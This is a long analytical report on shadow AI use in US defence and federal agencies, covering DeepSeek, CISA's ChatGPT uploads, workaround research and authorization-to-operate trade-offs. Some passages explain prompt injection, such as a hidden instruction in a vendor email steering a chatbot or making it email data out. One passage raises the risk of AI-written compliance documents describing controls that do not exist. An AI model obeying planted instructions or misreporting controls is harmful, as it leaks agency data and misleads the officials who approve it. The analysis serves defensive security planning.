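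The department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on the day the report was due. NOTUS's article on the launch mentions the order from Congress but gives no findings. The law doesn't require the department to publish the report, so any findings may have gone only to the committees. Even the committees may not have learned how common unapproved use is, because the law requires an assessment of the risks, not a count of users.

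### DeepSeek on work computers

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in the United States in January 2025. Within days, Defense Department employees were connecting to its servers in China from their work computers. They could do so for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, blocked the website late on 28 January, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in The Star.

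Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people had done this. The department's IT experts were still working out how much employees had used the chatbot directly through a web browser. Direct use matters because DeepSeek lets other companies run its models on their own servers, and a prompt sent to one of those servers need not go to China. Connection records show only that a computer reached the site, not what anyone typed.

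DeepSeek's privacy policy made the exposure worse than with an American chatbot. Under the policy, the company stores user data on Chinese servers, under Chinese law, and complies with government requests for it, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). Shortly after the launch, researchers also found a serious security gap at DeepSeek that had left more than a million records, including users' prompts, open to public view, according to *Large Language Models*, an article by DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer. Prompts from Pentagon computers could have been among them, though DeLaCerda doesn't report that any were.

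In February 2025, US senator Budd sent a letter asking the department's chief information officer about the episode (Budd, 2025). The senator cited an earlier report on mobile apps as a sign that misuse on staff devices might go beyond isolated incidents. FedScoop reports that many other federal agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, also limited DeepSeek on their devices and networks. But staff who wanted an outside chatbot could easily choose a more familiar one.

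### A permitted leak at CISA

The other well-known case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, who became acting director of CISA, the US civilian cyber-security agency, in May 2025. He soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked the chatbot for most of its employees at the time.

Politico reported in January 2026 that Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, none were classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts their public release. Security sensors detected the uploads and set off several automated warnings.

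Hansen, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, writes that Gottumukkala reportedly last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees, but Politico's sources described warnings as late as the first week of August. Both accounts could be true if the sensors flagged the July uploads late. Hansen doesn't say when the exception expired. If it ended in July, any uploads in August were unapproved.

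CISA's public affairs director told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", and that the use was short-term and limited. If so, this was a leak through a permitted route, not strictly shadow AI, although Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) uses it as an example of shadow AI. The two problems need different fixes. CISA already blocked ChatGPT by default, so a stricter block for everyone else would not have stopped a user with an exception. The exception would have needed tighter terms, such as a ban on uploading marked documents. If it already had such a ban, the uploads broke the terms even though the tool was approved.

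DHS reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security but did not publish the outcome, according to Open Magazine's *Trump's Indian-Origin Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive US Government Files to ChatGPT*. On 5 February 2026, Senator Grassley (2026) asked CISA for the review, a list of the uploaded documents and the scope of the permission. Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, to another post. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) places the move amid several concerns about Gottumukkala's leadership, so the review's findings can't be inferred from the move.

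### What happens to a pasted document

Suppose a supply officer copies a list of missing spare parts, marked as CUI, into a personal account with a commercial chatbot. The company's servers store the text in the account's chat history. The officer has already broken a Defense Department instruction that, DeLaCerda explains, allows staff to handle CUI only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors. In March 2026, the National Archives office that oversees CUI across the government also issued guidance on using such information with AI (ISOO, 2026).

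How long the company keeps the list depends on its terms and the type of account. Until the company erases it, anyone who takes over the officer's account or breaks into the company's systems can read it, and so can an employee with the right access. A court may also be able to order the company to hand it over. A year of parts lists in one chat history could show a foreign intelligence service which equipment a unit struggles to keep running, though a single list may be of little use.

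The company may also use the list to train later models. In March 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on users' text unless they opted out, while Anthropic's required them to opt in, but companies can change such terms. DeLaCerda says one user's text could theoretically appear in another user's answer, but notes that developers reduce the risk by doing much of the training before they release a model. A model is also much less likely to reproduce a passage that appeared once in its training data than one that appeared many times, so for a single parts list, storage is probably a greater danger than training.

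These risks aren't inherent in the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and doesn't use it for training. But approving a system for controlled unclassified information (CUI) doesn't solve every confidentiality problem. DeLaCerda points out that military prosecutors and defence lawyers work in the same corps, and neither should be able to see the other's prompts.

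With a personal account, the agency also has no log of the conversation. If the chatbot company later announces a breach, security staff can't tell whether the parts list was exposed, or even whether the officer had an account. CISA's sensors were able to detect the uploads, but would have missed them if the files had been sent from a private phone. Butler notes that an AI feature inside approved software can be just as hard to detect, because network monitoring may show only that software.

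Unapproved chatbot use can leave official records incomplete even if nothing leaks. Agencies must keep certain records and release some of them on request, and Butler warns that the laws requiring this did not anticipate staff using outside AI services. If the officer used the chatbot to compare vendors and a losing vendor challenges the decision, part of the reasoning may exist only in a private account.

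Prompt injection remains possible. A vendor's email can carry a hidden instruction into a commercial chatbot as easily as into GenAI.mil, and the officer may bring the distorted comparison back to the office. The chatbot company's defences may be better than the agency's, but the agency's permission limits no longer apply. If the officer has connected the account to a private mailbox, an attacker could try to use a hidden instruction to make the chatbot email the parts list out.

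An ordinary outside chatbot can't reach the agency's files, so the only information exposed is what the officer gives it. An AI browser on a work computer would be much more dangerous, because it could act on any internal site where the officer had logged in.

### Is a prompt the same as a public post?

A prompt typed into a commercial chatbot normally goes to one company, and an outsider who wants it has to break in, take over the account, get it through legal means or wait for a mistake like DeepSeek's. A public post can be read by anyone immediately and copied by search engines. The common warning that using a commercial chatbot is the same as posting publicly is therefore wrong as a description, but it is reasonable as a rule of caution because staff may not do either with CUI.

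CISA has also had a leak that was open to the public, unlike the contracting documents in ChatGPT. In May 2026, reports described a contractor's employee who had kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software code. Grassley (2026), who was still calling the ChatGPT matter "allegations", wrote in a June letter that at least two security companies had found the repository and alerted the agency. The cloud keys reportedly kept working for another 48 hours, during which anyone who had copied them could have tried to use them.

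Staff who treat every prompt as public can also become falsely confident that removing the sensitive details makes the rest safe to paste in. DeLaCerda warns that the line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear. Removing details also makes the answer less useful, so the user is tempted to put them back. A supply officer might ask about "a pump", get generic advice, and then add the pump's model, the ship's name and its sailing date.

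An agency can find a public post, see exactly what it contains and ask the site to remove it. A prompt in a private account is worse in this respect, because the agency may never learn that it exists. Even in the CISA case, where the agency knew about the uploads, Grassley was still asking six months later whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents.

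## Does restriction push staff to commercial chatbots?

Staff often use unapproved tools when no approved tool does the job. There is much less evidence that they leave a good approved tool because security staff have limited its permissions, and an outside chatbot can't get around most of those limits anyway.

### Three versions of the claim

"Restriction" can refer to three problems. A supply officer may have no approved chatbot, a poor one that runs an old model or loads slowly, or one that runs a good model but lacks a permission the work needs, such as opening web pages.

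An agency can supply a missing tool or improve a poor one without expanding the tool's access, so neither problem is an argument against least privilege. The agency has to accept more prompt-injection risk to reduce shadow AI only if narrow permissions themselves drive staff to unapproved chatbots.

Restriction usually pushes staff to an outside chatbot only if that chatbot can do something the approved tool can't. If GenAI.mil can't search the stock records, ChatGPT on the officer's phone can't either. The table applies this test to six limits, assuming an ordinary commercial chatbot with no connection to the agency's systems.

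| What the approved tool can't do | Would an outside chatbot help? |
|---|---|
| Search internal records | No, unless the officer exports them, and then the approved tool could read the upload too |
| Read work email | Only email that the officer pastes in or forwards |
| Enter orders in an agency system | No |
| Open web pages | Yes |
| Return a finished spreadsheet | Yes |
| Accept personal data | Yes, though the rules forbid this too |

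Restricting web access is the clearest example of a defence against prompt injection that could push staff to commercial chatbots. The missing spreadsheets and the rule on personal data are unrelated to prompt injection. An AI browser on a work computer would be an exception to the table because it could reach internal sites.

The other limits could still push staff to commercial chatbots indirectly. An officer who learns that the approved tool can't open the mailbox may stop using it and then paste emails into the chatbot that is already open at home. The cause would be effort and frustration, which security researchers were studying long before chatbots.

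### What security research predicts

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The main factors were the benefits and drawbacks of compliance for the employees themselves, and those they thought it had for the company. The "budget" is the limited effort a person will spend on security. Each demand uses up some of it, so people may refuse a small request that they would have accepted if it had come first.

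On this theory, the same limit on a tool's permissions could drive staff to outside chatbots in one office and not in another, depending on what other security requirements they face. Removing an unrelated annoyance, such as having to upload the same files for every query, might reduce the use of outside chatbots as much as widening the tool's permissions would. But 17 interviews can only suggest why people break rules, not show how many do.

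A larger study, *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a multinational company. All 118 understood that their information was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Even so, 53 said that security had blocked their main task at some point, and 43 had resorted to methods the company did not prescribe. One employee had learned to ask outsiders to change a file's extension so that it would get past the company's filters.

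Kirlappos and colleagues call this "shadow security", in which employees who care about security but think they can't follow the official rules invent their own. One employee copied files with an unencrypted USB stick and then deleted them from the stick. An officer who removes the unit's name from a parts list before pasting it into ChatGPT does much the same thing, and may have the same false sense of security.

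The employees volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have had stronger views on security than their colleagues. The interviewers also didn't press them to admit breaking rules, which probably lowered the counts.

*How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) is the research closest to the question of narrow permissions. It examines how 118 people in a multinational company dealt with limits on what they could access. The matching number and shared author suggest that both papers used the same interviews, so their findings shouldn't count as independent. Bartsch and Sasse concluded that access problems significantly reduced both productivity and security. The problems came mostly from the procedures for changing permissions, which could be slow, and from inexperienced people making the decisions.

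Staff responded in part by sharing passwords. In the interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, 13 people described using coworkers' accounts because they needed access immediately and the official process was slow. One new team member waited about four months for access and used other people's logins in the meantime.

These employees got around narrow permissions by borrowing wider ones inside the company. Someone whose AI tool can't see the stock records might ask a colleague to run the query, or borrow the colleague's login. That would weaken security even if nobody used a commercial chatbot. If the tool inherits its user's permissions, a planted instruction could then reach everything the colleague can open.

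### Workarounds in hospitals

Koppel, Smith and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and interviewed 19 security and IT specialists. They found that working around the rules was normal and that staff often taught it to newcomers as correct practice. Hospital units shared one password and taped it to the device. One doctor's dictation system logged users out after five minutes, and the doctor estimated that logging back in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

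Some of the problems did involve permissions. Trainee doctors changed departments every 30 days, and an administrator had to reset their access each time. They could lose access to a former patient's records while a colleague still wanted their advice about that patient. In some hospitals, nurses sometimes logged in as doctors.

Hospital staff also kept unofficial records. Nurses carried a single page listing every task for every patient, and a dental hygienist kept a separate record because the official system wasn't precise enough. The hygienist's record is a fairly close parallel to shadow AI, because the hygienist turned to another tool when the official one was poor. Wider permissions would not have made the official system more precise.

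Another hospital study points to more ordinary causes. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Most interviewees thought people would share logins because they were short of time or had no computer at hand.

None of this research seems to have compared similar staff under tight and loose permissions, so it can't show how much rule-breaking the permissions caused. Hospital staff also had patients waiting, which is a stronger reason to break a rule than a late pump order. The studies make it plausible that restrictions lead to workarounds, but they don't show whether staff would use an outside chatbot.

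### Messaging apps

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) is better evidence on military staff, although it concerns messaging apps rather than chatbots. The Senate Armed Services Committee's leaders requested it after Defense Secretary Hegseth used the commercial messaging app Signal for official business. The office reviewed seven of its own reports from 2021 to 2024 and found repeated use of unauthorized systems. When staff were sent home during the pandemic, some used unauthorized video-conferencing apps and their own laptops, printers and phones because parts of the department were unprepared for mass telework.

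That is direct evidence that staff use outside apps when they have no approved tool. But the DoD Office of Inspector General also found that some people used outside apps because the apps looked secure, and they might have done so even with an approved alternative. Hegseth presumably had better access to approved systems than almost anyone else in the department, yet he asked for a system to control a personal phone from inside a secure office, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in ‘Signalgate’ aftermath* (2025). Convenience and habit can evidently influence which tools people use even when approved ones exist.

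The department repeated its ban on outside messaging in several memos between 2016 and 2023, but staff still broke it. The DoD Office of Inspector General therefore recommended supplying approved tools that meet operational needs, work on mobile devices and have a "user-friendly interface". The department's chief information officer partly agreed, and conceded that the current system did not fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages with coalition partners. That gap gives commanders a reason to use an outside app that can reach those partners, though the reason is unrelated to prompt injection.

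The review couldn't establish how common the practice was. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a department-wide assessment to find out, but the office responsible for intelligence and security offered only a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a later request for data. Five years after the pandemic began, the department still had no count for messaging apps, so one for chatbots seems unlikely soon.

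### The USB ban and the Space Force pause

In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned USB drives from Defense Department networks after a worm called agent.btz spread through the networks, including classified ones. It relaxed the ban in February 2010, allowing drives for essential missions under strict conditions. For those 15 months, units that had used drives because their connections were slow had to move files some other way.

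The return of limited use suggests that the ban had hampered operations, but the military doesn't seem to have published how many hours staff lost to it or how many people kept using drives despite it. The case of the employee in the shadow-security study who used an unencrypted USB stick is better documented. The employee gave two reasons, which were not having an encrypted stick and saving time. Issuing an encrypted stick would have removed the first reason without relaxing the rule.

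The Space Force's pause on generative AI is more relevant here. On 29 September 2023, Lisa Costa, the service's chief technology officer, barred its personnel from using government data in generative AI tools without official approval. A spokesperson said the pause was temporary, to find a way to use the technology while protecting the service's data, and that guidance might follow within 30 days.

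Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* quotes Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, who predicted that the ban would push people to their personal devices and create "more shadow IT and more cyber risk". Chaillan had founded Ask Sage, one of the tools affected by the ban, and said that about 500 Space Force members had used it in six months. His prediction needs outside support because the ban was bad for his business.

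The prediction seems plausible for people who already relied on a chatbot, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of personal use before and after the pause. Even if the prediction was right, it was about losing a tool altogether, so it is little evidence of what the same 500 people would have done if the service had let them keep Ask Sage without, for example, its connection to outside websites.

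### Other reasons to go outside

Some staff probably use commercial chatbots out of habit. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, about a year and a half before NIPRGPT opened, so early users had time to get used to it. Their conversations and saved instructions are also in their private accounts, and moving them takes effort. Changing the approved tool's permissions would do little to break the habit or make moving easier.

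Looser permissions also wouldn't help staff who prefer a model that hasn't been approved yet. In December 2025, officials told DefenseScoop that a panel on GenAI.mil listed ChatGPT, Grok and Claude as coming soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, and Claude never did. In the meantime, someone who preferred ChatGPT could use Gemini, wait, or use ChatGPT on a personal phone. In the shadow-security study, 38 of the 118 employees said that slow IT support or slow set-up of access had at times led them to devise their own solutions.

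Some staff didn't know that they had an approved tool. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, blamed low early use of its AI on confusion about where to go, what the tools were for and what the rules were, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). Michael was praising the new platform by comparison, but some troops gave DefenseScoop a similar account, saying that heavy advertising had made more people aware of GenAI.mil than of the department's older models. Telling these staff about the approved tools may have helped more than giving them extra permissions.

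Staff may also want to keep their questions private. Several service members asked who could see what they typed into GenAI.mil. An officer who wants help wording a complaint about a commander has reason to avoid a system that the department runs. There is no good estimate of how many staff have this concern. Tools with more access usually need more logging, so widening permissions could make these staff more reluctant to use them.

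### Did outside use fall when approved tools arrived?

The Defense Department has not published before-and-after figures on its staff's use of commercial chatbots. DefenseScoop found troops who had used only public chatbots before GenAI.mil, including the infantry corporal who drafted a company's procedures on the new platform. These troops started using the approved tool, but neither their cases nor Graham's figure of two million weekly users shows whether people stopped using the public ones.

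The Coast Guard had not adopted GenAI.mil when the other five services had. DefenseScoop notes that the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own rules on AI, so any difference in outside chatbot use between it and the other services could come from those rules rather than from the lack of GenAI.mil.

The best before-and-after figures come from private firms. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling cloud services, reports which accounts its customers' staff use for generative AI. Its data run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. Over that year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

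Netskope also reports that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled, so approved accounts may have replaced fewer personal ones than it first seems. The table applies these figures to an imaginary firm that grew from 100 AI users to 300 over the year.

| Accounts used | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Organisation's only | 21 | 159 |

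The first column adds up to 99 because of rounding. The number of people using personal accounts rose about 80%, from 78 to 141, while their share of all users fell. The calculation is rough because it applies averages from many firms to one, but it shows that outside use can grow even when the percentage falls.

The approved accounts may still have helped a great deal. At a rate of 78%, 234 of the 300 users would have used personal accounts. Whether the approved accounts prevented 93 of those cases depends on what the new users would have done without them. Some would have opened a personal account, and others might never have tried AI at work.

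Netskope interprets the growing number of people who use both kinds of account as a sign that approved tools lack the convenience or features people want. Narrow permissions could explain this growth, but habit or a preference for another model could explain it equally well. Some of these people may use their personal accounts only for personal questions.

The average firm also saw twice as many incidents of staff sending sensitive data to AI apps. Since the number of users tripled, incidents per user fell by about a third. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data rules for these apps, so many leaks probably went undetected. Monitoring company systems would also miss data sent from private phones.

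### Which version fits the evidence?

Of the three versions, the lack of an approved tool has the most support. It explains the telework cases directly. It also fits the shift towards managed accounts in private firms and the high rates of personal logins that Public First found among enthusiastic AI users with poor access to approved tools.

The claim that poor tools push staff to commercial chatbots is plausible but has weaker evidence. Staff did complain that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, but their complaints don't show that anyone switched to a commercial chatbot. Lopez reports that ChatGPT and Grok became available to staff on 31 August 2026. If staff had been using the public versions because they lacked approved access to those models, connections to them from the department's computers should have fallen in September. The department could check this in its network records,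 at least for sites it hadn't already blocked.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether narrow permissions push staff to commercial chatbots. Research on access control shows that such permissions cause workarounds, but the best-documented one is borrowing a colleague's access. The gap in coalition messaging suggests that staff will have a reason to switch to an outside product when it does something essential that the approved one can't. Most limits on what an AI tool may read or change inside an agency don't give them that reason, so it would be a mistake to loosen those limits mainly to reduce unapproved AI use.

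### A staggered rollout

An agency could test whether narrow permissions push staff to commercial chatbots by widening one permission in some offices before others. The new permission would need to allow something that commercial chatbots can do and no approved tool in those offices already can. An agency whose staff have only Microsoft 365 Copilot, with web search switched off, would be a good place to try this.

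Suppose the agency has 120 such offices. It could divide them at random into four groups of 30 and switch on web search for a new group every two months. All the offices would get the same model, training and publicity from the start, so those couldn't explain a difference between the groups. In each period, the agency would compare the use of outside chatbots in offices that had web search with their use in offices still waiting for it. If a popular new chatbot came out halfway through, it would affect both sets of offices.

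The agency could use network records to see how often work computers connected to commercial chatbots and roughly how much they uploaded. For private phones, it would need a survey that people could answer honestly without risking their jobs. In a method called randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they used an outside chatbot for work that month. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person used one. If a share s of all answers is "yes", the estimated share who used one is 2s − 1, so 60% answering "yes" would mean that about 20% had done it.

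The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 answers from offices that had web search and 2,000 from offices still waiting for it, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points, and larger if people in the same office tend to behave alike. The survey could detect a fall from 20% to 10%, but would probably miss one from 20% to 17%.

If outside use fell only where web search was on, the lack of web search had been driving some staff to outside chatbots. If it fell everywhere after the training, staff had probably not known what the approved tool could do. If it didn't fall at all, habit or a preference for other models would be more likely explanations, and the agency could switch web search off again without expecting more use of unapproved chatbots.

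Web search could also let Copilot send data out, so the trial should start in offices that handle little controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the tool should not be able to open arbitrary addresses. The result might not apply to offices with more sensitive work, where staff may be more careful about what they paste into a chatbot.

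## How do authorizing officials weigh capability against injection risk?

Under federal guidelines, an authorizing official should balance a system's security risk against the work it supports, but the official gets far more information about the risk. The standard paperwork describes what could go wrong with a tool and how its owner plans to prevent it. It doesn't require estimates of how many hours staff will lose to a restriction, or how many documents they will paste into outside chatbots because of it.

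### The authorization package

The procedure comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). NIST, the US standards agency, can't impose it on national security systems by itself, but the Defense Department helped write it. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) lists it among the standards that assessors used for the NIPRGPT chatbot.

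Suppose a supply office wants a tool that reads vendors' emails and enters orders. The system owner, the manager responsible for the tool, prepares a package for the authorizing official. It includes a security plan that lists the controls, such as limits on which programs the tool may call. Assessors test those controls and report any deficiencies, and a plan of action sets out how and when the owner will fix them. If the tool handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official also reviews the package.

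The official also hears from other senior staff about how important the work is and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. NIST calls balancing security with mission needs "paramount", so an official who considers only the risk isn't following the framework. But the standard package has no estimate of how much time staff would save with a tool or lose to a restriction, though the official can request one as extra information.

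The package may also contain little about prompt injection. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a think tank's comment to NIST, argues that the existing frameworks assume deterministic software, which does only what it was programmed to do. A test of whether the tool keeps proper logs, for example, gives the same result whether the model obeys one planted instruction in 35 or one in three. FDD wants assessors to test agents for prompt injection before the first approval and again after significant model updates. In early 2026, agencies were already using agents, but NIST was still writing sets of controls specific to them. An official could therefore have received a package that met every requirement but didn't include an attack success rate.

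### Approving, denying and accepting risk

The official can approve the tool, approve it with tight conditions, or deny it. The first two differ only in degree, because every authority to operate comes with terms. For the supply tool, the terms might require a person to approve each order and bar the tool from sending mail outside the department. The approval also has an expiry date, unless the agency monitors the system well enough to replace the date with regular reviews.

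NIST (2021) rules out interim approvals because they might let a half-finished system run indefinitely. An official can still approve a short test in a real office while the system's owner puts the controls in place. A second organisation can also issue an "authorization to use" based on the first organisation's authorization package instead of starting again.

Officials deny approval when they find the risk unacceptable. If the tool is already running, it has to stop. The owner and the official then revise the plan of action, and the owner can apply again. Officials can also withdraw an approval if the risk grows or the owner breaks the terms.

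Significant changes to a system can trigger a new review, and a new model version may well count as a significant change. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded far more often against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.7, so tests of one version are a poor basis for approving another. Giving the supply tool access to stock records should certainly count as a significant change, even if the model stays the same.

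Some risk remains after every fix. Authorizing officials who accept it judge that the organisation can tolerate it, and they answer for that judgement. The agency keeps a record of the known deficiencies and watches for changes that would make them more serious. A deputy can do all the preparation but can't accept the risk. The system owner can't accept it either, because owners have an interest in getting their tools approved.

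An official who accepts the risk for the supply tool agrees that some planted instructions will succeed and that the office can tolerate whatever the tool's permissions would then allow. The official's signature lets investigators identify who accepted the risk if an attack succeeds, but it doesn't make an attack less likely.

### Who gets the blame?

If a planted instruction makes the supply tool send a file to an attacker, investigators can open the authorization package, find the deficiency and see who accepted it. If the official makes the tool read-only instead, and 40 supply officers each spend an extra 15 minutes typing in every order, nobody investigates the lost time. If one of those officers pastes a vendor's bid into ChatGPT at home, the agency will probably never know, and if it does find out, it will blame the officer rather than the official who restricted the tool.

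After CISA's acting director uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT under an exception, a senator asked the agency what the exception covered. Nobody seems to have asked what work CISA's other employees couldn't do because they lacked ChatGPT. The Five Eyes guidance advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, so an official who refuses a tool can cite it, while one who approves an agent for sensitive work has to explain why it doesn't apply.

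An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to restrict a tool too much, even after judging the risk correctly. This is an inference from how the process assigns responsibility, and nobody appears to have measured how much it affects decisions. Many officials probably consider the work lost to restrictions, and a commander who wants a tool can complain loudly. Since January 2026, Defense Department officials have also been under heavy pressure to approve AI systems faster.

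### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with testing, certification and contracting. Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to make risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

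The strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the department's research chief. The board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute and escalate other obstacles for an immediate decision. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and offices to accept one another's authorizations quickly. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

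In a speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth went further and said the department now treated barriers to authority to operate as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. That treats a delayed approval as the same kind of problem as the harm the approval process is supposed to prevent.

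This partly corrects the incentive to refuse, because someone senior now cares about delays. The Department of War ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and said that future funding would depend mainly on usage and impact. But none of these measures would show an official how much sensitive text staff were pasting into outside chatbots, or which restriction was slowing them down most. Usage can also rise because a restriction makes staff type more prompts to finish the same job.

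Congress required the department to adopt an AI security policy that covers prompt injection, and the board can't waive that requirement. The board could presumably waive individual rules in the policy that the law doesn't specify.

Approvals still take time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that the department announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February. ChatGPT became available almost seven months later, after what Defense One calls months of security testing. Hegseth had promised Grok for January, but Vincent reports that it was added on the same August day as ChatGPT. The 30-day target covers new models but not necessarily new suppliers, and contracts or engineering may have caused some of the delay. Still, the testing evidently continued despite the pressure for speed.

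### The case for faster approvals

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, says an authority to operate can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. By then the model is out of date. A supply office that applied in December 2024 could just now be getting the 2024 model it applied for.

An old model is less useful and usually easier to hijack, so a slow security review can leave staff with a less secure tool. This is a strong argument for quickly approving a new model when the tool's permissions stay the same, but a much weaker one for quickly approving wider permissions.

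Stanley's office is testing AI agents that write the compliance documents. This could shorten the wait without lowering the standard, as long as human assessors still test the tool themselves. If they rely on the documents instead, a model could describe a control that nobody has put in place, and the official might unknowingly accept a risk.

Stanley also wants to release systems when they are about 80% ready, then find and fix what is broken. That approach suits a tool that drafts memos, because staff can correct a bad draft, but not one that can send controlled unclassified information (CUI) outside the department, because fixing the flaw won't bring back the data.

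Other officials stress competition with foreign militaries. Breaking Defense reports that Andrew Mapes, another senior official in Stanley's office, told a conference that the department can't take five to ten years to introduce something new. Mapes's colleague Robert Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'", but he also praised the staff who test whether AI workflows are safe and reliable.

Rise8's *cATO Playbook*, a software company's guide to continuous authorization, argues that the current process imposes an "immense cost of delay" on soldiers and citizens. It cites research in which the software teams that delivered fastest also had the most stable systems. Good teams may be better at both, so this doesn't show that faster approval makes a system safer. The research gives some support to replacing occasional large reviews with constant monitoring, which NIST allows once a system has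 passed a full initial review.

### Is oversight now negotiable?

Critics of the strategy object that it treats oversight and speed as opposites. They argue that every system used to have to pass security tests, but offices can now bargain over them. The department has also lost procurement staff to retirements, buyouts and cuts, so fewer people are left to judge which requirements are safe to waive.

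Under the old baseline, authorizing officials could accept a deficiency, but they had to do so personally and answer for it. The strategy doesn't assign responsibility for the risk after the board waives a requirement. The board can increase a risk that someone else has to accept if responsibility stays with the authorizing official, while a committee shares responsibility if it moves to the board. The department could fix this by requiring each waiver to name the person who accepts the risk.

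The critics' argument is less persuasive as a defence of the old process, because some of the requirements may do little for security. If no one could waive them, staff would have to wait for tools for no good reason.

Michael Aaron Cody's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that accreditation can't predict how people will behave across millions of conversations, and that a convenient chatbot gradually makes them careless. According to SOAA, Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, thought GenAI.mil probably improved security because some staff were "probably" already using AI on their home computers. Both could be right, since an easy approved tool may lead staff to type in more sensitive text while also moving that text to a safer place. Neither gave figures that would show which effect is larger.

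### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot, from its networks. Three months later, the Department of the Air Force said that NIPRGPT had an authority to operate and could hold controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. It said independent assessors had checked the chatbot, and a military red team, which plays the part of an attacker, had tested its models and infrastructure. The chatbot also had no access to systems outside its authorized boundary, which would have limited what a planted instruction could do. Some of these protections may have been added after the block.

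In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, explained the block on NIPRGPT. He said the tool had been valuable for training, but "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and some sensitive contract data. The Army also had to keep official records and answer public requests for them. NIPRGPT's terms already banned personal data, so Garciga may have doubted that users would comply.

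Gabriel Chiulli, another Army technology official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the block was part of a move from experiments to full-scale use, which needed a proper governance framework. Neither official is quoted as mentioning prompt injection. The department's best-known refusal of a language-model tool therefore seems to have been mainly about data handling and record-keeping.

The Army and the Air Force could reach different decisions about NIPRGPT without either being wrong. NIST gives an official who authorizes the use of another organisation's system the same responsibility as one who approves a new system. An Army official who accepted NIPRGPT would have been responsible for a chatbot that the Air Force controlled and could change. The Army also opened its own Enterprise LLM Workspace at about the same time, so blocking NIPRGPT probably disrupted its work less than it would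 have in a service with no alternative.

### The approval of GenAI.mil's agents

By April 2026, agents on GenAI.mil had an authority to operate at IL5. An unnamed department official told Breaking Defense that the authorization showed the agents met rigorous security controls within a framework that set "clear operational boundaries", and that the department was extending its proven security models to AI.

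Staff had already built more than 100,000 agents, far too many to review one by one, so the approval must cover the platform and the limits it places on every agent. That is sensible if the limits are tight, and at the time they were. The agents could use only public sources and uploaded files and could not send email. A hijacked agent could have distorted a draft, and might have leaked an uploaded file through a web request, but it couldn't have changed the department's records.

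The official's appeal to proven security models is less convincing, because FDD complains that those models were built for software that doesn't choose its own actions. An IL5 approval is also better evidence of the cloud's security than of whether the language model will obey a planted instruction. The official gave no attack success rate and didn't list the boundaries.

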